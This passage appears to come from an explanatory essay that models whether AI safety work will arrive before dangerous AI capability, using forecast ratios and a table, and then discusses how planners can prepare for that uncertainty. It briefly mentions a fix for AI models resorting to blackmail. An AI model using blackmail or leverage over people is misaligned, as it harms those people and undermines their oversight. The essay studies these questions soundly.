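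An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose forecasters expect adequate safety and dangerous capability each to arrive in a median of three years. Suppose also that the two waits are independent and lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of each follows a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 0.7. Because e^0.7 is about 2, each then has about a two-thirds chance of arriving between 1.5 and 6 years from now.

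1. Safety comes first if ln(safety wait) − ln(capability wait) is below zero.
2. This difference also follows a bell curve. Its centre is ln(safety median ÷ capability median), and its standard deviation is √(0.7² + 0.7²) = 0.99.
3. With equal medians the centre is ln(1) = 0, so safety comes first half the time.
4. If safety really takes twice as long and capability half as long, the medians are 6 and 1.5 years. The centre moves to ln(4) = 1.39, which is 1.39 ÷ 0.99 = 1.40 standard deviations above zero. A bell curve has about 8% of its area that far below its centre.

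| What happens | Safety median | Capability median | Chance that safety comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both estimates are right | 3 years | 3 years | 50% |
| Only safety takes twice as long | 6 years | 3 years | 24% |
| Only capability takes half as long | 3 years | 1.5 years | 24% |
| Both of these errors | 6 years | 1.5 years | 8% |
| Both take twice as long | 6 years | 6 years | 50% |
| Both errors reversed | 1.5 years | 6 years | 92% |

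The chance depends only on the ratio of the two medians. Forecasters can be badly wrong about both without harming the comparison if they are wrong in the same direction, but two moderate errors in opposite directions nearly settle it. An error of a factor of two is not extreme in this history. In 2021, Steinhardt's forecasters erred in opposite directions, by factors of about two for robustness and five for mathematics.

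Independence is the least realistic assumption, because AI that speeds up capability research will probably speed up safety research too. This helps safety catch up only if AI speeds up safety research more than capability research. A shared speed-up moves both dates together, so chance is less likely to reverse their order. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms, the 8% falls to about 2%.

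In the same model's 8% case, delaying dangerous capability by one year raises the chance that safety comes first to roughly 16%, and a two-year delay raises it to roughly 26%. This supports both Amodei's view that a year or two could matter a great deal and Lifland's view that it may not be enough.

### Does the record apply to safety research?

A sceptic can reply that forecasting errors about chess, driverless taxis and mathematics are weak evidence about safety research, which is a different kind of work. Hardly any dated forecasts about safety research have come due. The 2021 forecast about adversarially altered images is an exception, but it covers only one narrow problem. OpenAI's estimate for aligning superintelligence isn't due until July 2027.

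Parts of safety research are also easy to check, and those parts have sometimes gone quickly, as with Anthropic's fix for blackmail and its AI agents' work on measurable failures. If most of the remaining work is like this, estimates of how long safety will take may be far too long. In that case, the reversed errors in the table, which give a 92% chance that safety comes first, are the better guide.

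The reply is right that nobody should treat 8% as a forecast. But this is an argument for more uncertainty, which the model can include. If planners double the spread of both estimates from 0.7 to 1.4 to reflect how little they know, the chance in the 8% case rises to 24%. Adding still more uncertainty would move it closer to 50%, but never above. Someone who wants to plan on safety arriving first needs evidence about safety research itself, and its successes so far are mostly on failures that researchers already knew how to measure.

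Safety researchers could begin to supply that evidence with little effort by dividing a problem into parts, as Armstrong and colleagues advise. A laboratory could publish dated forecasts for small safety results, such as how often a test will detect a fault that another team has planted, and score them a few months later. After two years, researchers would have enough ratios to see whether they tend to err in one direction.

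### Planning without a reliable date

Defence planners prepare for some attacks they think unlikely, without first agreeing on the probability. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AI forecasts the same way, as a range of situations to prepare for. Some preparations, such as training government staff to test AI systems and setting up ways for countries to coordinate, are worth making whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2050.

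Other measures make sense only on a particular timetable, so planners need to know what evidence should trigger them. Sarma and colleagues suggest tying security measures to what models have been shown to do, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat even before anyone sells it. Governments can tie help for workers to observed job losses, but they have to build the system for delivering that help before the losses occur.

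They say planners should reconsider a long timetable if, for example, AI systems complete software projects of several weeks alone or substantially automate more than half of AI research. They advise against automatic trip wires because AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy didn't change dramatically after any one of them. That history can also support the opposite conclusion. If people tend to explain a threshold away once AI has crossed it, planners have more reason to decide in advance who must respond and how quickly.

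Preparing early also has drawbacks. Strict rules may favour large companies that can afford to comply, and may hold back useful research. Sarma and colleagues warn that anyone can defend almost any amount of spending by pointing to a possible catastrophe. Planners can limit this problem by estimating how much a measure would change the outcome. For example, a one-year delay raises the chance that safety comes first by 14 percentage points when the medians are equal, and by about 8 points in the worst case in the table.

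Instead of relying on dates, developers could also make each step in capability depend on finished safety work. If a company doesn't train its next model until the current one has passed agreed tests, the safety work comes first even if the estimates were wrong. This works only if the tests measure the right thing and rivals accept the same condition. Researchers currently have no agreed test for alignment.

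Some heads of AI companies expect human-level systems within one to four years. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of the research programmes and institutions they recommend would not be ready on that timetable. The measures that could still help are those a company or government can put in place within months, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft.
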